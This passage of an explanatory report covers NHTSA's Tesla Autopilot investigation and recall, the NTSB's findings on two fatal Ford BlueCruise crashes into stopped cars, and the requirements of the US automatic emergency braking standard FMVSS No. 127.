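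NHTSA has not explained why it built its case on driver engagement instead of detection. One likely reason is that poor detection would have been harder to call a defect. Other carmakers' systems also struggled with stationary vehicles, and in 2017 the agency had cleared Tesla's AEB because it was in line with the rest of the industry. NHTSA would have had to show that Tesla could have detected more stopped vehicles without a harmful increase in false braking, while it was also investigating Teslas for braking too often.

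A remedy was also easier to find, because Tesla could quickly rewrite its warnings, whereas no software update was certain to make a car stop for every stationary vehicle at highway speed. But this approach does not fix the car's failure to detect stopped vehicles and relies on the driver to make up for it. It works only if better reminders make drivers watch the road.

### What 956 crashes showed

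By the end of August 2023, ODI had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. It examined 446 of them, from January 2018 to August 2022, using video, data recorders and vehicle logs. For the other 510, reported over the following year under the Standing General Order, it relied mainly on Tesla's written descriptions, with video and logs for only some. NHTSA published the results in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) and in the summary that closed the case, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024).

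ODI set aside 489 of the 956 crashes. In 165 another vehicle was at fault, in 131 the evidence was inconclusive, and in 81 Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash. Another 75 involved the test version of Full Self-Driving. The remaining 467 fell into three groups.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
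| The Tesla lost grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver cancelled the steering by accident while cruise control stayed on | 111 | 0 |

The frontal crashes made up less than half of the total but caused all 14 deaths, in 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA also lists 49 injuries, but it counted injuries only in the 143 frontal crashes it had examined in detail, so the true number is probably higher. ODI left another 16 fatal crashes out of the 13, seven because Autopilot was unrelated or not fully engaged, four because another vehicle was at fault, four because the evidence was inconclusive, and one because it involved Full Self-Driving.

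For 109 of the 143 frontal crashes, ODI could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, more than the 3.5 seconds a driver needs at 70 mph. When it was visible for two to five seconds, the outcome would have depended on speed and on how quickly the driver reacted. When it was visible for less than two seconds, braking alone would rarely have avoided a collision at highway speed, although NHTSA noted that an attentive driver could still have made it less severe.

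These times may somewhat overstate how long a human driver had to react. People can see a vehicle several hundred metres ahead before they realise that it is not moving, especially at night, so a hazard that was visible for six seconds may have been recognisable for less. This matters less for the 19 crashes in which the hazard was visible for ten seconds or more. ODI also had direct evidence of what drivers did in 135 incidents. The driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82 per cent of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78 per cent.

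The frontal group included much more than parked emergency vehicles. In July 2023 a 2023 Model Y on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of an articulated lorry turning across its path. The crash was fatal and much like the one in Florida seven years earlier. In March 2023 a 2022 Model Y in North Carolina seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. ODI found that an attentive driver could have avoided the Virginia crash, and could have avoided the North Carolina crash or made it less severe.

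The third group in the table arose because the car stopped steering itself but kept its speed if the driver turned the wheel hard enough. A driver who did not notice would let the car drift out of its lane. Of the 55 such crashes that ODI studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

### How Autopilot compared with rival systems

ODI sent questions to twelve other carmakers in 2021 and later tested some of their Level 2 systems on the road. It concluded that Tesla was an "industry outlier" because the company combined weak checks on the driver with a system that would operate in a wide range of conditions.

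Autopilot resisted drivers' attempts to adjust the car's course, and a firm enough turn of the wheel switched off the automatic steering. The other systems ODI tested paused while the driver steered and then resumed automatically. According to ODI, Tesla's design can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, because a small correction switches off the feature. Autopilot was also easy to switch on, and it steered and controlled speed with more authority than the other systems, which gave drivers more confidence in it.

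ODI also argued that the name "Autopilot" suggests a car that does not need its driver, while other companies mostly use words such as "assist" or "team". In 2017 NHTSA had treated the name as outside the scope of its investigation.

NHTSA described the result as a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected Autopilot to do and what it could do. The comparison of Autopilot with rival systems supports the finding about driver engagement, but it is qualitative. NHTSA has not published scores for the rival systems, or crash rates per mile that would show whether their drivers hit fewer obstacles. The comparison also doesn't show that other cars detect stationary vehicles better. Ford cars using BlueCruise hit stopped cars in two fatal crashes.

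### The recall

ODI presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla on 16 October 2023, and they met several more times until 4 December. Tesla filed a recall on 12 December. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) covers 2,031,220 cars built between October 2012 and 7 December 2023 with Autosteer, the feature that steers under Autopilot. The defect, according to the report, is that in certain circumstances the "prominence and scope" of Autosteer's controls may not be enough to prevent misuse by the driver.

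The remedy was a software update, which Tesla began sending out over the air in mid-December. NHTSA later divided it into five parts.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers do not notice that the steering has switched off | An optional setting turns on Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With it, overriding the steering also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks as the car approaches traffic controls |
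| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as they turn on Autopilot | Closer monitoring just after they engage it |
| Drivers stop paying attention later on | Autopilot is suspended for a week after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
| Alerts are small and low on the screen | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

None of these changes helps a Tesla detect a parked police car. After the recall, drivers could still use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, although the car checked on them more strictly there. A driver who looks away for eight seconds on a clear highway with a hand on the wheel would benefit mainly if the new checks got the driver to look up in time.

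According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8 per cent, had received the update by the end of 2025. About 90 per cent had it by the first quarterly report, in spring 2024. By comparison, dealers had updated only 56 per cent of the Nissans in the Rogue campaign by June 2020.

NHTSA closed EA22-002 on 25 April 2024, because Tesla had recalled every car with Autopilot.

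### Tesla's position and its safety figures

Tesla stated in its recall filing that it did not concur with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars "in the interest of resolving" the investigation. It stressed that the driver is the operator of the car and must keep their hands on the wheel and attention on the road at all times, stepping in when necessary. Tesla said the risk arises when a driver misuses Autosteer, and it reported only nine warranty claims that might be related to the problem.

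NHTSA and Tesla both accept that Autopilot's controls may not prevent misuse, but NHTSA also found that Autopilot's design led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. NHTSA's closing summary therefore overstates the agreement when it describes the agency's analysis as in line with Tesla's conclusion in the recall filing. By filing a recall, Tesla accepted the legal duty to fix the cars but not NHTSA's explanation of why they crashed.

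Tesla has long argued that its cars crash less often with Autopilot on. NHTSA gave this some early support in a 2017 report, which used Tesla's data on mileage and airbag deployments to calculate that the crash rate fell by almost 40 per cent after Tesla installed Autosteer. But the calculation compared all the miles driven before and after installation, not miles with Autopilot on and off, and only about a third of the cars had been driven at all before installation. Other changes, such as software improvements or drivers getting used to their cars, could have caused the fall, so it is weak evidence that Autopilot itself prevents crashes.

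Tesla also publishes a Vehicle Safety Report, which gives the distance driven per crash with and without Autopilot. It has shown a longer distance with Autopilot on, but a direct comparison is misleading because people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. For example, a car might crash once every 4 million miles on highways and once every million miles elsewhere, whether Autopilot is on or not. If drivers used Autopilot only on highways and did half of their manual driving there, the figures would show 4 million miles per crash with Autopilot and 1.6 million without it. Autopilot would look 2.5 times as safe even though it made no difference. In August 2022 NHTSA asked Tesla for the data and assumptions behind its report, including how it accounted for road type and the cars' age.

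In April 2024 NHTSA said that Tesla does not know about every crash involving its cars. The cars send crash reports over the mobile network, so Tesla may receive nothing if there is no signal or if the crash damages the antenna. Most of the reports it receives concern crashes that set off an airbag, a seat-belt pre-tensioner or the pop-up bonnet that protects pedestrians. In NHTSA's data for 2021, airbags deployed in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. ODI also found crashes with Autopilot engaged for which Tesla's cars had sent no report.

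If Tesla counts crashes the same way with Autopilot on and off, these gaps need not distort that comparison much. They matter more in comparisons with the national average. Counting mainly airbag crashes for Tesla but every crash known to the police for the national figure would make Tesla's cars look far safer than average.

The reporting system can also make Tesla look worse than its rivals. Most other carmakers told ODI that they rely mainly on customers to report crashes, so they may never hear of many that Tesla's cars would report automatically. NHTSA did not think this fully explained the difference in reported crashes, but it based its finding on the circumstances of individual crashes, such as how long the hazard was visible and what the driver did, rather than on crash rates. This evidence can show that Autopilot failed to keep drivers attentive in hundreds of crashes, but not whether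 drivers crash more or less often with Autopilot than without it.

### The doubts about the remedy

ODI closed EA22-002 and on the same day opened a recall query, RQ24-009, to examine whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) records 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. Nine were frontal, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental override of the steering. None caused a reported injury.

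These crashes show that the remedy did not eliminate the problem, but they do not show whether the remedy reduced it. The count of 20 in just over four months is well below the earlier rate of about 17 a month, which is based on the 216 crashes of the same three types that ODI counted in roughly the year to August 2023. But the difference is not a reliable measure of the remedy's effect, because the newer count was preliminary, ODI may not yet have learned of some crashes, and the update reached cars gradually. To measure the effect, investigators need the distance driven on Autopilot with and without the new software. ODI asked Tesla for those figures, week by week, in a letter of 6 May 2024.

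In that letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), ODI also objected to the remedy itself. When the agency's test centre covered the cabin camera, it found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. This matters most for cars without a working cabin camera, because they rely on the steering wheel to monitor the driver, as the cars did in the crashes that led to the investigation.

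The single-pull setting was meant to help drivers who did not realise that the steering had switched off. It was off by default on cars already on the road, and owners had to turn it on in a menu. Drivers who did not know about the problem were unlikely to look for the setting, and those who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving. ODI asked Tesla how many cars had it turned on and why it was not the default.

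Tesla had also changed the software since the recall. It altered the sensitivity and timing of the closer driver monitoring that follows engagement, so the cars on the road no longer had exactly the remedy Tesla first sent out. It also released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and crashes in which a car entered a turning lane at high speed. ODI had raised both issues with Tesla before the recall and wanted to know why Tesla had left these updates out of it. As with the emergency-light update in 2021, the question was whether Tesla had repaired a safety defect without a recall.

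ODI asked Tesla to explain how it had developed each part of the remedy and whether it had estimated how many crashes each part would prevent. The agency has not published an assessment based on the answers. By early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the recall query, it had not announced a decision to close the query or a further recall of Autopilot's driver controls.

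## Ford BlueCruise and two fatal crashes into stopped cars

Tesla's recall dealt with attention checks that drivers could pass by resting a hand on the wheel. Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, tracks the driver's eyes with a camera. Even so, two Ford Mustang Mach-E electric cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph in early 2024, eight days apart, killing three people. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

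BlueCruise is a Level 2 system with two modes. The hands-free mode works at up to 80 mph and only on "Blue Zones", which are motorways that have been mapped in detail and meet Ford's criteria. The other mode requires hands on the wheel and works at up to 113 mph on most other roads with lane markings. In both modes, if the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, the car displays a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still does not look back at the road, the alerts grow more insistent and the car eventually slows down.

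### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

At 9:48 p.m. a Ford Mach-E travelling east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a 1999 Honda CR-V that was stopped in the middle of three lanes. The Ford was going 74.7 mph at impact, about 5 mph over the limit, and the Honda overturned. The Honda's driver died and the Ford's driver had minor injuries.

The weather was clear, and the road was dry, straight and lit by street lamps. The NTSB calculated that the Honda was in view for the last 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A driver ahead of the Ford had avoided the Honda with a quick lane change. Neither she nor the Ford's driver remembered seeing any lights on the Honda, but police video shows its tail lights on and a hazard light flashing after the crash. A stretched filament in one bulb also shows that either a brake light or a parking light was on at impact. The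 NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped. Its driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.326 g/dL, four times the Texas legal limit for driving.

The Ford's driver, a 44-year-old man, was following directions to a charging station. Police found no sign that he was intoxicated. BlueCruise alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he looked at the central screen three times, for 1 to 1.6 seconds each time, and at the road three times, for one second in total. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

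The car's airbag computer recorded that AEB was on but had not requested any braking. A separate BlueCruise module should have stored what the camera and radar detected, but it recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power had stopped the recording, although the car's hazard lights were flashing when police arrived. Investigators therefore cannot tell whether the sensors missed the Honda or the system detected it but did not treat it as a hazard.

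### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

At 3:16 a.m., a Toyota Prius was stopped in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia after breaking down, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had pulled up behind it to help. A Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph while the Elantra's driver was getting out and the Prius driver was standing beside the car. Both men died. The impact pushed their cars into a passing Toyota Corolla, whose driver was unhurt.

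The crash happened in a long-term work zone where the speed limit had been reduced from 55 mph to 45. The road curved to the right, and little light from the street lamps reached the spot. The Corolla's driver remembered seeing hazard lights on a stopped car. The NTSB estimated that a driver had a clear view of the Elantra from at least 524 feet (160 metres), which is five seconds at the Ford's speed and nearly eight at the limit. But a Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford in the same lane may have hidden the Elantra from the Ford's driver and sensors until it swerved around the stopped cars. The Genesis then lost control and hit the barriers.

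The Ford's driver, a 23-year-old woman, told police she had been drinking. The NTSB estimated from a hospital test, taken three and a half hours after the crash, that her blood alcohol had been between 0.14 and 0.19 g/dL when she crashed, above the legal limit of 0.08. Another test found the active ingredient of cannabis in her blood, but the laboratory had no record of when the sample was taken. She is charged with DUI homicide, and the case had no trial date at the end of March 2026, according to Newsday (2026).

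Twenty-six seconds before the crash, BlueCruise alerted the driver to look at the road. For the last five seconds, it recorded her as attentive, with high confidence. A cabin camera image taken two seconds before impact shows her facing forward with what looks like a phone in her left hand, at the top of the steering wheel. Phone records show that she was not calling or texting, but they do not cover other apps.

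This time the BlueCruise module did record the crash, though only from two seconds before impact.

| Time before impact | What the camera and radar together reported | Car's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 s | A moving vehicle 71 m ahead, probably the Genesis, already in the next lane | None |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | No vehicle | None |
| 0.4 s | A stationary vehicle 15 m ahead, confidence 0 out of 5 | None |
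| 0.2 s | A stationary vehicle 8 m ahead, confidence 0 out of 5 | None |
| Impact | A stationary vehicle, confidence 0 out of 5 | Collision warning requested |

The module does not record whether the warning sounded, but it would have come too late to help. A car braking at 0.8 g needs about 66 metres to stop from 72 mph. Even if the Ford had braked with full force when it first reported the Elantra, it would have hit the car at about 63 mph.

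The camera never reported a threat, so the late detection probably came from the radar alone. Yet a stored image from one second before impact shows the Elantra about 100 feet ahead and the shape of a person beside it. The Ford's pedestrian detection works only up to 50 mph, so it could not have helped.

### Why the cars did not brake

Ford had set its adaptive cruise control to ignore stationary objects at 62 mph and above, or 65 mph by the NTSB's account, though the car still slows for traffic that brakes to a stop ahead of it. According to NHTSA, Ford did this because of the risk of false detections at long distances.

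ACC is more exposed to this problem than AEB because it brakes more gently and so has to decide earlier. Braking at 0.3 g, which is firm for a comfort feature, ACC would need 130 metres to stop from 62 mph and 191 metres from 75 mph. AEB braking at 0.8 g would need only 49 metres from 62 mph. At 130 metres, a one-degree error in the radar's angle amounts to about 2.3 metres, well over half a lane. The module in the Philadelphia car reported vehicles only up to 150 metres away, less than the 191 metres ACC would need from 75 mph.

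Ford also told the NTSB that it was concerned about the effect of sudden, needless braking on surrounding traffic. NHTSA was investigating Tesla's cruise control for the same fault at the time. Ford's setting prevents some of this braking, but at highway speed BlueCruise will maintain its speed as it approaches a stopped car, even if the sensors have identified the car correctly. The owner's manual warns that ACC is not a crash warning or avoidance system, but does not mention that ACC ignores stationary vehicles above a certain speed.

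AEB has no such cut-off. According to the manual, it can detect both moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed. But it brakes only when the combined camera and radar data reach the highest confidence level, five out of five. The collision warning has no confidence threshold. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to reach level five for a stationary vehicle at high speed and at night. So a driver could not count on AEB where Ford had switched off ACC's response.

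The Mach-E had done well in the safety tests of its time, but those tests had cars approach a stopped vehicle at no more than about 50 mph, so the NTSB was not surprised that AEB had not helped. The new US standard will require AEB to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph. It will also require AEB to brake at up to about 90 mph, but does not specify how much.

Even late braking could have made a large difference. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit an obstacle at about 39 mph if it began full braking 146 feet (45 metres) away, the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. Citing a study of US crashes, it put the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at 76 per cent at 74 mph and less than 1 per cent at 39 mph. These figures are relevant to the Honda's driver but hardly to the two men in Philadelphia, who were outside their cars or getting out.

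The Philadelphia data suggest that the deliberate limit on ACC was not the only obstacle. In the last two seconds, the car reported no stationary vehicle until it was 15 metres away, so ACC would have had nothing to respond to before then even without the limit. The recording does not show whether the sensors had detected the Elantra earlier, and there is no recording from the San Antonio crash.

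### NHTSA's investigation

ODI learned of both crashes through the Standing General Order. On 25 April 2024, the day it closed its Autopilot investigation, it opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24-012, covering an estimated 130,050 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024. NHTSA confirmed that BlueCruise was on just before both collisions. It planned to examine how the system drives and how it monitors the driver.

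On 17 January 2025 ODI upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA25-001, and revised the number of cars to 129,222. By then it had also looked at other Fords and Lincolns with partial driving automation, about 2.54 million vehicles in all. Most of them have Lane Centering Assist, which steers and uses the same ACC but requires hands on the wheel. Across all these vehicles, NHTSA found 32 crashes and 2,004 non-crash reports.

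Only six of the 32 crashes were known to be frontal collisions of the kind under investigation. They were the two fatal ones and four others in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow-moving vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. Two of those four involved Mach-Es with BlueCruise, and two involved other models with Lane Centering Assist.

NHTSA also identified a trend in the non-crash reports, without giving a number. Owners complained that ACC had not slowed for a stopped or slow vehicle ahead and that they had expected it to. Some had to brake hard themselves, and in other cases AEB prevented a collision.

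The reported number of crashes is probably too low, because Ford has no reliable way of learning about them. It found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum for Mach-E owners. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. The cars send Ford data about BlueCruise, but not whether an airbag has deployed. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes under the order and Tesla reported 2,439, according to the NTSB. Differences in the systems and how much people use them may explain part of that gap, but Tesla's cars also report many crashes automatically.

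In June 2025 ODI sent Ford 25 questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), with answers due by 6 August. ODI extended the investigation to 2025 models and defined the alleged defect as a failure to avoid or mitigate a crash with a vehicle or object ahead. Ford had to explain every design decision that restricts braking according to the car's speed or the type of hazard, justify the thresholds it chose and list the alternatives it considered. ODI also asked how well customers understood what BlueCruise can do, and how many miles they had driven with it on. ODI could use the mileage to calculate a crash rate, which is missing from the published record.

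NHTSA's investigation was still open when the NTSB finished its own in spring 2026, according to the news site ArcaMax. As far as the public record shows, NHTSA had not closed its investigation or announced a recall by early December 2026.

### What the NTSB concluded

In both crashes, the NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and linked it to overreliance on BlueCruise, but the contributing causes differed.

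| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Why the driver did not respond | Distraction, probably by the navigation screen | Impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone |
| Contributing causes | BlueCruise and AEB could not detect and respond to the Honda; the Honda was stopped in a traffic lane, possibly because its driver was drunk | The driver was going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone; Ford had not properly combined its speed-limiting system with BlueCruise |

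The NTSB listed the failure to detect a stopped vehicle as a contributing cause only in the San Antonio crash, although the Ford in Philadelphia also failed to react. It emphasized speed in the Philadelphia crash because AEB would have been more likely to work at 45 mph.

BlueCruise's five-second driver-monitoring timer restarted whenever the driver glanced at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds. The San Antonio driver could therefore look at his screen for most of the final five seconds while the system classed him as attentive. Counting the two earlier alerts, the NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, expects a warning once glances away add up to 10 seconds in any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The driver received an alert eight seconds before impact, early enough for him to stop,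 but a brief glance was enough to cancel it.

The Philadelphia investigation also showed that the driver-monitoring system could miss phone use. In November 2024 investigators put a stand-in driver in a parked Mach-E, matched his position to the cabin picture, and asked him to look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The system classified his gaze as directed at the windscreen, whether the phone was upright or sideways. When he looked at the same spot without a phone, it correctly recorded that he was looking down. The camera sits on the steering column and cannot see an object held above it, so the system measured the direction of his eyes without detecting the phone.

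Ford's Intelligent ACC adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it and can set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. The NTSB inferred that Intelligent ACC was off in the Philadelphia crash, because the car was going faster than the 65 mph the system would have allowed in a 45 mph zone. This assumes that the camera had read the signs, since the car's map still showed the old limit of 55 mph, which would have allowed 75. Even 65 mph is above the speed at which, according to NHTSA, ACC stops responding to stationary vehicles.

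BlueCruise also did not adjust for the work zone. Narrower lanes could have switched off the hands-free mode, but the lanes there were still wide enough for it to stay on, and a lower speed limit alone had no effect on it.

Drivers of these cars could turn AEB off and still use BlueCruise, though AEB came back on the next time they started the car. Neither driver in the two crashes had turned it off, but the NTSB objected that allowing this removes a layer of protection when drivers are likely to pay less attention.

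### The recommendations and the replies

The NTSB (2026) made six new recommendations and sent them out in letters on 14 April.

| Number | Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| H-26-1 | Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for partial driving automation that cover the combined use of safety systems such as AEB, designs that keep drivers engaged, misuse and complacency, and maximum speeds based on what the system can do |
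| H-26-2 | NHTSA | Require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify the manufacturer automatically of crashes that it must report |
| H-26-3 | NHTSA | Require these cars to record whether the system was available and engaged, the alerts it gave, and faults in it and in related systems such as AEB |
| H-26-4 | NHTSA | Require driver monitoring that adds up short glances, distinguishes the road from a phone held in front of it, and times its alerts to keep eyes off the road as briefly as possible |
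| H-26-5 | Ford | Make the same improvements to driver monitoring in new vehicles |
| H-26-6 | Ford | In new vehicles, require AEB to be on during BlueCruise, and set Intelligent ACC's speed tolerances to suit the system's abilities, the traffic and the road |

The NTSB also repeated a 2022 recommendation that NHTSA require new cars to detect drunk drivers and prevent or limit their driving. Congress had ordered a rule on such technology by November 2024, but NHTSA has not issued one.

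The letters asked for answers within 90 days, by mid-July. No formal reply from the Department, NHTSA or Ford has become public. The NTSB marked the response to H-26-3 unacceptable from the start, because the recommendation replaces three from 2017 on which the Department and NHTSA had not done enough. It was more patient on H-26-4 because NHTSA is already researching driver monitoring.

Ford publicly replied that it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration". It added that the NTSB had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, and that alcohol was a key factor in "these incidents", according to CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*. That wording doesn't distinguish who was impaired in each crash. In San Antonio the drunk driver was in the stopped Honda. The journalist David Shepardson reported that Ford attributed impairment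 to a Mach-E driver in only one of the two crashes.

Ford also said that neither AEB nor Intelligent ACC had been found to be a factor, according to ArcaMax. This is hard to reconcile with the probable causes, which include AEB's failure to respond in San Antonio and the way Ford had integrated its speed control in Philadelphia. Ford pointed out that it had already dealt with part of H-26-6, because BlueCruise has required drivers to have AEB on since version 1.4. Both crashed cars had version 1.0, but the board concluded that the crashes would have happened with a newer version too, according to CBT News' *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise*.

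None of the recommendations calls for Ford to make adaptive cruise control respond to stationary vehicles at highway speed. The two addressed to Ford apply only to new vehicles, so they would not change the Mach-Es already on the road.

### How much was the driver, and how much the system?

The case against the driver is strongest in the San Antonio crash. At 75 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.8 g must notice an obstacle about 3.6 seconds before the car would reach it to stop in time. The Honda was in view for 12 seconds. At night it takes time to realise that a vehicle ahead is not moving, but the driver in front avoided the Honda, and an attentive driver would very probably have done so too.

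It is less clear whether an attentive driver could have avoided the Philadelphia crash. At 72 mph a driver needs about 3.5 seconds' notice to brake to a stop, and the road allowed a clear view for only about five seconds. If the Genesis blocked that view for more than a second and a half, even a sober and attentive driver could not have stopped in time, though steering might still have helped. At 45 mph the driver would have needed less than three seconds' notice and had nearly eight. The NTSB's judgement that an attentive driver could probably have reacted in time is based on that lower speed. The Ford's driver was responsible for her speed, but BlueCruise maintained it through a work zone.

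Neither driver could have behaved this way for long in an ordinary car, because someone who looks at a screen for most of half a minute while steering by hand will usually drift out of the lane or have to look up. BlueCruise removes that feedback by steering the car, so its alerts have to replace it. The NTSB cites several studies in which drivers using partial automation spent more time on phones and screens than when driving themselves. People are also bad at spotting rare dangers. In one laboratory experiment where only 1 per cent of road scenes contained a hazard, participants who saw each scene briefly missed 57 per cent of the hazards.

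Research on partial automation offers little evidence of a safety benefit to weigh against the fatal crashes. An IIHS study of Nissan and BMW cars found that those with partial automation did not have a lower crash rate than those with crash-avoidance systems alone. The study did not include BlueCruise, so it is only indirect evidence about Ford's system.

The NTSB ruled out unfamiliarity with the system as a factor. The San Antonio driver had covered nearly 12,000 miles in his car and seemed to understand BlueCruise when he spoke to Ford. But experience with the system may mislead drivers. Adaptive cruise control routinely slows for moving traffic and for cars that stop in front of it, and a driver can cover thousands of miles before meeting a vehicle that was already stationary when the sensors first detected it. With no specific warning in the manual, an experienced driver could reasonably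 believe that the car would brake.

This may be NHTSA's best argument if it seeks a recall. In the Autopilot case, NHTSA treated misuse as part of the defect because Tesla's design made it foreseeable. Ford took more precautions, restricting hands-free driving to suitable roads and checking the driver's eyes, and the NTSB credited it for both. But Ford knew that its cruise control would not respond to stopped vehicles at highway speed, because it had designed the system that way.

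Ford could remove the mismatch without better sensors by limiting hands-free driving to speeds below the threshold. Recommendation H-26-1 similarly calls for maximum speeds based on a system's abilities. On a highway like Interstate 10, where the speed limit is 70 mph, a car driving hands-free below the threshold would be slower than much of the traffic behind it, and few owners might want to use the feature. Ford could instead warn drivers plainly about the system's limitation, which would cost little, but a warning would not have made either driver look up.

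## What the US standard, FMVSS No. 127, requires

When the two Mach-Es crashed in 2024, no US rule set minimum performance for a car's AEB. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127 will be the first to do so. In 2017 NHTSA refused to write such a rule, but Congress overrode that decision in the Bipartisan Infrastructure Law, signed on 15 November 2021. The law directed the Department of Transportation to set minimum performance standards and to require FCW and AEB on all new passenger vehicles.

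NHTSA proposed the standard on 13 June 2023 in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2023) and received more than 1,000 comments, about 970 of them from individuals. It published the final rule on 9 May 2024, and the rule took effect on 8 July. Manufacturers must comply from 1 September 2029. Companies that build fewer than 5,000 vehicles a year for the US, and those that complete or alter other firms' vehicles, have until 2030. NHTSA has proposed delaying both dates by two years.

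The law required systems that respond to a vehicle or object ahead. NHTSA added pedestrian AEB under its general Safety Act powers because pedestrian deaths had been rising. The agency now argued that voluntary measures could not replace a standard. About 90 per cent of light vehicles built in 2022 had AEB, but the voluntary commitment's tests went no faster than 25 mph, and most rear-end crashes happen above that speed. Ratings had limits too, since only about 70 per cent of vehicles had electronic stability control and rear-view cameras while NCAP was encouraging buyers to choose them.

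The standard applies to cars, SUVs, pickups, vans and small buses with a gross weight of up to 10,000 lb, the same limit as the commitment's final goal. FCA, the US arm of Stellantis, wanted a limit of 7,716 lb, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubted that some heavier vehicles could build up brake pressure fast enough. In response, NHTSA cited brake tests of 30 vehicles, in which the larger pickups braked harder on average than some saloons and SUVs. NHTSA excluded low-speed vehicles, a class of small, slow cars, because it knew of none with AEB that it could test. Self-driving vehicles must comply. Zoox, which develops them, asked for an exemption, arguing that they have other ways to avoid a collision, but NHTSA left any special treatment to later rules.

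### The warning, the malfunction light and the off switch

The warning must work whenever the car is travelling at more than 6 mph and less than 90 mph towards another vehicle, or less than 45 mph towards a pedestrian. It needs both a sound and a light. The regulation's text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, specifies both in detail:

- The sound must have a fundamental frequency of at least 800 Hz, pulse 6 to 12 times a second, and be 15 to 30 decibels louder than the noise in the cabin. The car must turn down the radio and other audio while it sounds.
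- The light must be a steady red crash symbol, no more than 18 degrees above or below the driver's forward line of sight and 10 degrees to either side.

NHTSA had proposed a limit of 10 degrees vertically as well. It relaxed that limit so that carmakers could put the symbol in the upper half of the instrument panel and would not need a head-up display.

Several carmakers and IIHS thought these rules too prescriptive. IIHS pointed out that existing warnings prevent crashes even though their designs differ, and cited a 2017 analysis in which cars with FCW from three of five manufacturers had significantly fewer rear-end crashes. Cars from the other two showed no clear benefit, which could mean that some designs work better than others. The motoring organisation AAA supported a common design because it had found some warnings "hardly noticeable". NHTSA kept the rules and cited more than 35 of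 its own research projects on warnings.

A car must also check its AEB continuously for faults, including performance lost to dirt or ice on a sensor. If the system can no longer meet the standard, the car must show the driver a warning light. The light is for problems with the car, so it need not come on just because the road is slippery. Some commenters had understood the proposal to require that.

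Carmakers wanted to let drivers switch AEB off for towing, off-road driving and car washes. The final rule bans any control whose only purpose is to disable the system, except in police vehicles. AEB may switch off as a side effect when the driver selects a towing mode or low-range four-wheel drive, or turns on another system that would interfere with it. It must come back on the next time the driver starts the car, unless the car is still in low-range four-wheel drive. A car that meets the standard will not have the off switch that the NTSB criticised in early BlueCruise cars.

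### The tests with a vehicle ahead

In the track tests, the car must warn the driver, brake by itself and not touch the target. The driver does nothing in some runs, while in others a machine presses the brake pedal one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g without help from AEB.

| Vehicle ahead | Test car's speed, driver does not brake | Test car's speed, driver brakes |
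|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 10 to 80 km/h (6 to 50 mph) | 70 to 100 km/h (43 to 62 mph) |
| Moving at 20 km/h (12 mph) | 40 to 80 km/h (25 to 50 mph) | 70 to 100 km/h (43 to 62 mph) |
| Travelling at the test car's speed, 12 to 40 m in front, then braking at 0.3 to 0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h (31 or 50 mph) | 50 or 80 km/h (31 or 50 mph) |

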